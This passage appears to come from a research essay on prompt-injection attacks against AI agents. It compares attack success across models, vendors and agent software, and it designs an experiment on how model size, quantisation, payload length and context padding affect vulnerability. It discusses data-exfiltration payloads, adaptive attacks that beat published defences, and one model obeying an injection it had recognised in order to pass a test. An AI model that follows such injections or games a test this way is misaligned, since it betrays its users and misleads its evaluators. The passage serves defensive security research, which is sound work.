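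Whether an attack works also depends on the software that runs the agent. *INFUSE* repeated attacks that had worked in a simple command-line agent, using the same models and tasks, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again. Some of the rest would have failed on a second try in the original agent too, since these models don't behave identically every time. Still, the attack success rate in one agent program is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

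### Attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, so their results depend on how strong those attacks are. In b³, the 210 strongest attacks had an average score of 0.56 across models. Bazinska and colleagues removed the best attacks from the public version, and those that remained averaged 0.18. A developer who tested a model only on the public set could therefore underestimate its vulnerability to a determined attacker.

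Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. The 2026 competition's organisers retried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open model, never worked on Opus. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a well-defended model look almost invulnerable. The choice of attacks also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the live contest, but the fixed set succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL.

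An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker adjusts it to the specific model or defence. The competition paper cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), in which such attacks got past defences with a reported ASR of 0%. An attack that fails in all of a defence's published tests can still succeed after the attacker rewords it.

The contest included such a defence, the 70B model from *Meta-SecAlign*. Its developers had reported attack success rates of at most 4% on the fixed tests described earlier, but attacks that used its weights succeeded far more often. Contest participants could only keep trying, yet the contest paper still groups the model with the open ones that it calls generally less robust. Successes against it rose more steeply at one stage between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working strategy and reused it.

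The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than the choice of model. On the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, a single attempt made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already succeeded against at least one model, so an attacker without proven attacks would need more attempts.

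A low rate per attempt can still leave some goals out of reach. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or 324 for each on average. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, participants should have succeeded at least once in about

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%

of the scenarios. They did so in 13 of the 37, or 35%. The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, although participants may also have spread their attempts unevenly. An operator whose application resembles one of those 13 is at much greater risk than the average of 0.5% suggests.

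The contest gave participants unusual advantages, so these rates aren't forecasts of real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause, whereas someone planting instructions in a web page would usually have to guess both. But the agent had only one turn to act, so an attacker could not build up to the goal over several exchanges.

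Safeguards outside the model differ in how well they withstand an attacker who adapts. In ROGUE-AI, checks that looked for particular text in an agent's actions still let some harm through when the attacker rephrased the attack. None of the five models caused harm with user confirmation or with software that tracked where data came from. Neither safeguard depends on the model recognising an injection, and an operator can add both to a small local model or a large hosted one. The prompt warnings in *INFUSE* are easier to add, but their average of 14.3% comes from the same 20 attacks used without warnings. An attacker who knew about the warnings could write new attacks.

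### Comparing models from different vendors

Someone choosing between products can use these comparisons directly if the tests resemble the intended use. It doesn't matter to a customer whether Claude Opus 4.5 resists injection because of its size, its training or a filter. Differences between vendors can also be large enough to hide an effect of size. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 17 times that of Claude Opus 4.5, while ASRs within the Claude family differed by at most a factor of 2.6.

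Comparisons of deployed models can't show how making the same model larger would affect its vulnerability. Vendors seldom publish the size of their closed models, so researchers often have to use capability scores or product names instead. A more expensive version may also receive more defensive training, and a company may apply different filters to different products. Large, commercially hosted models don't necessarily have extra defensive training or effective filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition, and in *INFUSE* the highest attack success rate, 41.9%, was for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google hosts.

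Comparing models from one vendor reduces some of these differences, but the vendor can still train each one differently. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus come from the same developer and generation, and probably share much of their defensive training. If Opus resists more attacks, its size may have made that training more effective, or Anthropic may have trained it differently.

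## An experiment that could settle the question

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to vary it while keeping precision, training and serving set-up fixed, then vary each of those in turn. A factorial experiment does this by testing every combination of settings, which also shows how the settings interact, for example whether size matters more when the payload is longer.

### The combinations to test

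The experiment can use the task from the running example. The web page would contain filler followed by a payload, and the system prompt would contain the rule against sending out user data.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Model size | At least five sizes from one family |
| Precision | 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight |
| Payload | 1, 2, 4 and 8 dependent steps |
| Padding | None, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 tokens |
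| Served window | 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 tokens |
| Training | As released, and after the same defensive training at every size |

Padding lengths and context window sizes both increase by factors of four, so a single grid can test padding in absolute tokens and as a share of the window.

| Padding | 8,192 window | 32,768 window | 131,072 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
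| 16,384 tokens | 200% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 65,536 tokens | 800% | 200% | 50% |

Each row keeps the number of tokens constant, and each diagonal keeps their share of the window constant. If 16,384 tokens weaken the rule equally in the two larger windows, the effect depends on the amount of text rather than its share of the window. Displacement is possible only in the three cells above 100%.

Deleting the oldest text first would also delete the user's request in those three cells, leaving the assistant without a task. The test software should therefore cut the system prompt first and then the filler, but keep the request, the tool descriptions and the payload. It should also log the exact text that reaches the model. A control version would cut only filler, so that the model reads about as much filler with the rule still in place.

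The payloads should differ only in their number of steps. For example, the agent could be told to send a key in one, two, four or eight pieces, with each request after the first needing a code from the previous reply. The instructions should be equally long, and the agent should always be able to finish the user's task as well, because compliance can depend on whether an injection adds to that task or replaces it. In one comparison from *Role Boundary Plasticity*, Fisher's informal test of about 5,000 injections against 42 models, models obeyed 88.5% of calmly worded injections that asked for an addition to the answer, but only 34.4% of those that asked them to replace it.

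The goals also need to look real. Fisher's payloads asked for an odd code word. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials but obeyed it in 39 of those 62. It sometimes concluded in its reasoning that obeying was the way to pass the test.

To vary precision, researchers could use one quantisation method at every bit width and repeat part of the grid with a second method, since different 4-bit formats can change the same model differently. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) is a precedent for this part of the design. It tests combinations of Qwen3 model size, bit width, the number of weights that share a scale, and the amount of sample text, but it measures knowledge rather than security.

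### Which models could serve

Qwen3.5 is probably the most practical family. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) lists four dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The family also has a fifth dense model with 27 billion. All five accept 262K tokens, so researchers could serve every size with the same context windows.

Its weakness is that outsiders can't confirm that all sizes had the same training, because Qwen's model card for the 9B version mentions large-scale reinforcement learning but gives few details. The card's results also show that tool use doesn't always improve with size. The 9B model beats the 4B one by 66.1 to 50.3 on BFCL-V4, a test of tool calls, but scores slightly lower on TAU2-Bench, 79.1 to 79.9.

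Other families have different gaps:

| Family | Dense sizes | Training recipe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 36 trillion tokens in three stages, described in a report | Smaller models learned from larger ones after pre-training |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Models learned partly from larger ones during pre-training | The two smallest have shorter windows |
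| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Data, code and recipe are public | Only four sizes |
| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | One recipe, with data and code public | No instruction tuning, and all sizes are small |

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba trained the models on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and extended that range fourfold at inference, so results at the largest window in the grid would also depend on how well that extension works. Gemma 3's two smallest models accept 32K tokens and the others 128K, according to *XQDT* (2026).

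The last two families come from Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page lists up to 5 trillion training tokens for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the 32B, so even an open recipe can differ a little between sizes. The 1B model came later (The Letter Two, *Ai2 Unveils the Tiniest OLMo 2 Model*, 2025). Ai2 released Olmicro in November 2026 specifically so that researchers could compare sizes trained in the same way (Wiggers, *Introducing Olmicro*, 2026). oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) lists a 64K context window and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

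Researchers could give all five Olmicro models identical instruction tuning, which outsiders can't do with a finished chat model. But the largest, with only 2.7 billion parameters, would probably fail most eight-step tasks. A sensible plan is to run the full grid on Qwen3.5 and repeat the one- and two-step conditions on Olmicro, where training would be the same.

### Four things to measure

A run counts as adoption when the agent attempts an action that only the payload asks for, not when it just mentions the payload. Fisher's first scoring program searched the whole reply for the code word, so it counted refusals as adoptions when the model quoted the word to explain why it refused.

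Success at step j is the share of runs that complete that step among those that completed the previous one. For the first step, it is the share among runs with adoption. The completion rate is then

completion = q × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where q is the adoption rate and pⱼ is the success rate at step j. Unlike the q × pᵏ model, this doesn't assume that all steps are equally hard or independent.

The fourth outcome is benign utility, meaning how well the model completes matched tasks. If the payload tells the agent to find a key and send it in four pieces, the user in the matched task asks the agent to send a reference number in four pieces to an approved address. The page has the same filler but no injection. This comparison distinguishes models that resist the injection from models that can't carry out its steps.

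| Model | Completes the user's four-step task | Completes the attacker's four-step task | Attacker's rate divided by user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 24% | 0.80 |
| Large | 90% | 27% | 0.30 |

The two models have almost the same ASR, but the small one completes the attacker's task nearly as often as it is able to, while the large one usually doesn't complete it even though it could. If a model carries out both tasks equally reliably once it has started, the ratio in the last column equals q. If measured adoption is clearly higher than the ratio, the model abandons or mishandles the attacker's task more often than the user's, perhaps because it detects the attack partway. When the user's rate is close to zero, as it may be for a small model at 2 bits, the ratio is useless and only adoption is informative.

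Existing studies often lack this control. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports an average ASR of 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, but does not check whether the models' ordinary output was correct. Hadeliya and colleagues came closer by matching harmful tasks with harmless ones, but the harmful ones came from the user.

Researchers should also record whether the agent finishes the user's original task during an attack, because a model can resist the injected instructions and still fail to complete that task. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of only 8.4%, but its completion rate for users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

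### FAR AI's comparison of sizes

The best template for comparing attacks across model sizes is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) from FAR AI, a safety research organisation. They studied two model families, Pythia from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion. In the first version, released in July 2024 as *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, they found little or no benefit from size without explicit defences. The 2025 revision also compares what attackers and defenders each gain from more computation.

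Howe and colleagues turned most of the models into classifiers, for example to detect spam, by training each on 20,000 examples. An attacker then added a short string to the input to change the answer. One attack tried random tokens, while two others, Greedy Coordinate Gradient and BEAST, searched for effective ones. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model couldn't look vulnerable just because it was bad at the task.

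An injection study should copy this rule but also report results for the tasks that models of every size can complete. A small model may get only the easy items right, so under the rule alone each size would be tested on different items.

Without defensive training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack success rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. In a separate test of harmful requests to Qwen2.5 chat models, the larger models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

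They then trained the classifiers on successful attacks. On several tasks the ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation. Any lead they already had in robustness persisted but did not grow. Training against attack strings at the end of the input also gave larger models some protection against strings placed 90% of the way through, but no model size gained reliable protection against strings at the start. Defensive training in an injection study should therefore vary where the payload appears.

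For a given model size, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually require less computation than attack, but only if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested. These results concern short strings and mostly classifiers, so they provide little evidence about agents or payloads with several steps.

### Giving attackers equal budgets

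Fixed payloads would test how well each model handles known attacks. The study also needs adaptive attackers, since a defence that withstands fixed attacks may still fail when attackers adapt to it.

"Equal budget" can mean equal attempts or equal computation, and these give different results. Reading L tokens takes a model with N parameters about 2NL arithmetic operations. Training costs about three times as much per token, so pre-training on D tokens takes about 6ND. Howe and colleagues divided the cost of an attack by the cost of pre-training, which for m attempts gives

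2NLm / 6ND = Lm / 3D

If attempts against each model are limited to an equal share of its pre-training computation, the number of parameters cancels out. Every size in a family trained on the same number of tokens, such as Pythia, then faces the same number of attempts. Limiting attempts to an equal number of operations would instead allow about 34 times as many against Qwen3.5's 0.8B model as against the 27B one.

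*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many operations it takes to jailbreak Qwen2.5 at three sizes. A gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Most of that increase comes from the computation needed to run the larger model, which is about 15 times the size. Greater resistance to the attack accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.3.

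With ready-made templates, the cost rose only 2.8-fold, and after ten attempts the ASR was still 94% on the 7B model, compared with 99% on the smallest. The cost formula also includes a separate 8B model that judges each reply. This fixed cost is much larger than the cost of querying a 0.5B target with a template, so it can hide differences between model sizes. An injection study can leave out the judge, because it can check whether a request has reached the attacker's server.

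The number of attempts is the better main measure of an attacker's effort in indirect injection, because the attacker doesn't pay for the tokens and is limited mostly by how often an agent reads the page. The grid has 40 model versions (five sizes, four precisions and two kinds of training). An automated attacker could make 200 attempts against each version, revising its payloads on practice tasks. The researchers would then freeze the payloads and test them on new tasks. A second analysis should give the attacker equal computation against each version, since computation matters to attackers who download the model and search on their own machines.

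The experiment should also test each set of payloads on all the other versions, because attackers can develop an attack on a cheap model and use it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that strings optimised on Qwen2.5-0.5B worked against Qwen3-8B about 15% of the time.

### The statistical model

A logistic model can estimate all the effects together. If P is the probability of completion, then

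log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + b + β₁S + β₂K + β₃F + β₄D + β₅SK + other interactions + u

S is the number of times the parameter count has doubled from the smallest model, and K is the number of times the payload's step count has doubled, from 0 to 3. F is the amount of padding that reaches the language model, on a logarithmic scale, and D is 1 if the software cut the rule and 0 otherwise. The term b has a separate value for each reduced precision, because earlier tests give no reason to expect a straight line from 16 bits to 2. The random effect u differs for each payload, so that 20 trials of one strong payload don't count as 20 independent findings.

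The interaction β₅ shows whether the effect of size changes with the number of steps. Suppose β₁ is −0.20, β₅ is 0.15, and the interactions involving other factors are zero. The 27B model is about 5.1 doublings larger than the 0.8B one. If the small model had an ASR of 50% for both one step and eight steps, the large model's would be about 27% for one step (5.1 × −0.20 = −1.02 in log-odds) and about 78% for eight (5.1 × 0.25 = 1.28).

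The researchers should fit the same statistical model to adoption. If size raises completion only because larger models make fewer mistakes, it would have no effect on adoption. They should also let the effect of size vary between payloads, since some wording may work mainly on small models.

### How many trials

Suppose the true completion rates in two cells are 40% and 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each cell needs about

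n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50] / (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 384

independent trials. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a reasonable target. By comparison, Fisher ran six trials per condition, and zero successes in six are compatible with a true rate of up to 46%.

Trials that share a payload are not independent. With m trials per payload and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each payload appears ten times in a cell and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the cell needs about 1,440 trials from 144 payloads. Repetition can't make up for too few payloads, since with 40 payloads and the same ρ, even an unlimited number of trials would be equivalent to only about 133 independent ones (40 / 0.3). Using the same payloads in both cells helps because differences in their general strength then partly cancel out.

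The full grid has 1,600 cells, since the three windows need only one shared condition without padding. At 390 trials per cell, it would require 624,000 attacks and as many harmless runs. But most of the questions concern averages over many cells. With 50 trials per cell, each combination of size and step count would still get 4,000 attacks, and the total would fall to 160,000 runs, including the harmless ones. The researchers could then save the larger samples for a few comparisons chosen in advance.

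Each of the four groups needs about 780 independent trials to detect that the gap between two model sizes grows by 10 percentage points when the injected instructions go from one step to eight. That is twice as many per group as a simple comparison needs.

Five sizes give only five data points for a trend across size, however many trials each model gets. A straight line through five points has to explain about 77% of the variation between them to be statistically significant. An unusual training run at one size could create or hide a trend, which is another reason to repeat the study in a second model family.

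### What would count against each explanation

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The effect of size on completion grows with the number of steps | Large models gain no ground between one step and eight |
| Training | The size gap shrinks once every size has the same defences | The gap stays as wide, or widens, against adaptive attackers |
| Window | Displacement starts at the same amount of padding for every size served with the same window | It starts at different amounts, although the window and software are the same |
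| Precision | Vulnerability changes consistently only at very low bit widths | It changes in the same direction at 8 or 4 bits across sizes and methods, or doesn't change at 2 bits |

The capability explanation doesn't depend on premise 2, which requires adoption itself to rise with model size. If adoption falls as models get larger, premise 2 is wrong for that model family, regardless of how completion changes.

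Testing the training explanation requires defining "the same defences". Larger models learn more from each example but need more computation to train, so training every model on the same number of examples would favour large models, while using the same amount of computation would favour small ones. Saving checkpoints during training would let the researchers compare model sizes both ways.

Howe and colleagues ask whether many-shot attacks succeed because they contain more examples or because models built for long inputs are easier to attack. Varying the served window could also help answer this. If the same examples work equally well on one model at 32,768 and 131,072 tokens, the window setting itself makes no difference.

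A result that isn't statistically significant would not refute any of these explanations, because the study might have missed a real effect. The researchers should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. To show that two rates near 45% differ by less than 5 percentage points, they would need about 1,700 independent trials in each group. Comparisons averaged over the whole grid could include that many if the grid has enough different payloads.

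### What existing studies cover

None of the main studies varies the served window while keeping the model fixed, and none combines several sizes, precisions and step counts.

| Study | Requirements it meets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Many sizes with one recipe (Pythia), attacks fitted to each model, control for competence | Agents, steps, padding, precision |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Attack costs compared across sizes | Only three sizes, no injection |
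| Yin and colleagues | Five sizes of Qwen3 at one precision, quality measured without attack | Common recipe, steps, adaptive attacks |
| Yu and colleagues | Five sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy measured on harmless prompts | Largest model at a different precision, mostly simple payloads |
| *INFUSE* | Agents, users' tasks scored with and without attack | Few sizes per family, precision |
| Khodayari and Acharya | Small to large models, errors counted separately from resistance | One family, longer payloads, adaptive attacks |
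| AgentDojo | Goals of 1 to 20 steps, completion checked by a program | Adoption, sizes within one family |
| Silent Egress | One request compared with four | Only one model, completion rate not reported |
| Kaya | Same models at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Injection, steps, larger models |
| Banterhearts | Same models at six precisions, with short and long padding | Injection, steps, 16-bit baseline |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Padding up to 200,000 tokens, matched harmless tasks | Injection, sizes within one family |
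| Phan and colleagues | Same injections in short and long text | Common recipe, precision, steps |
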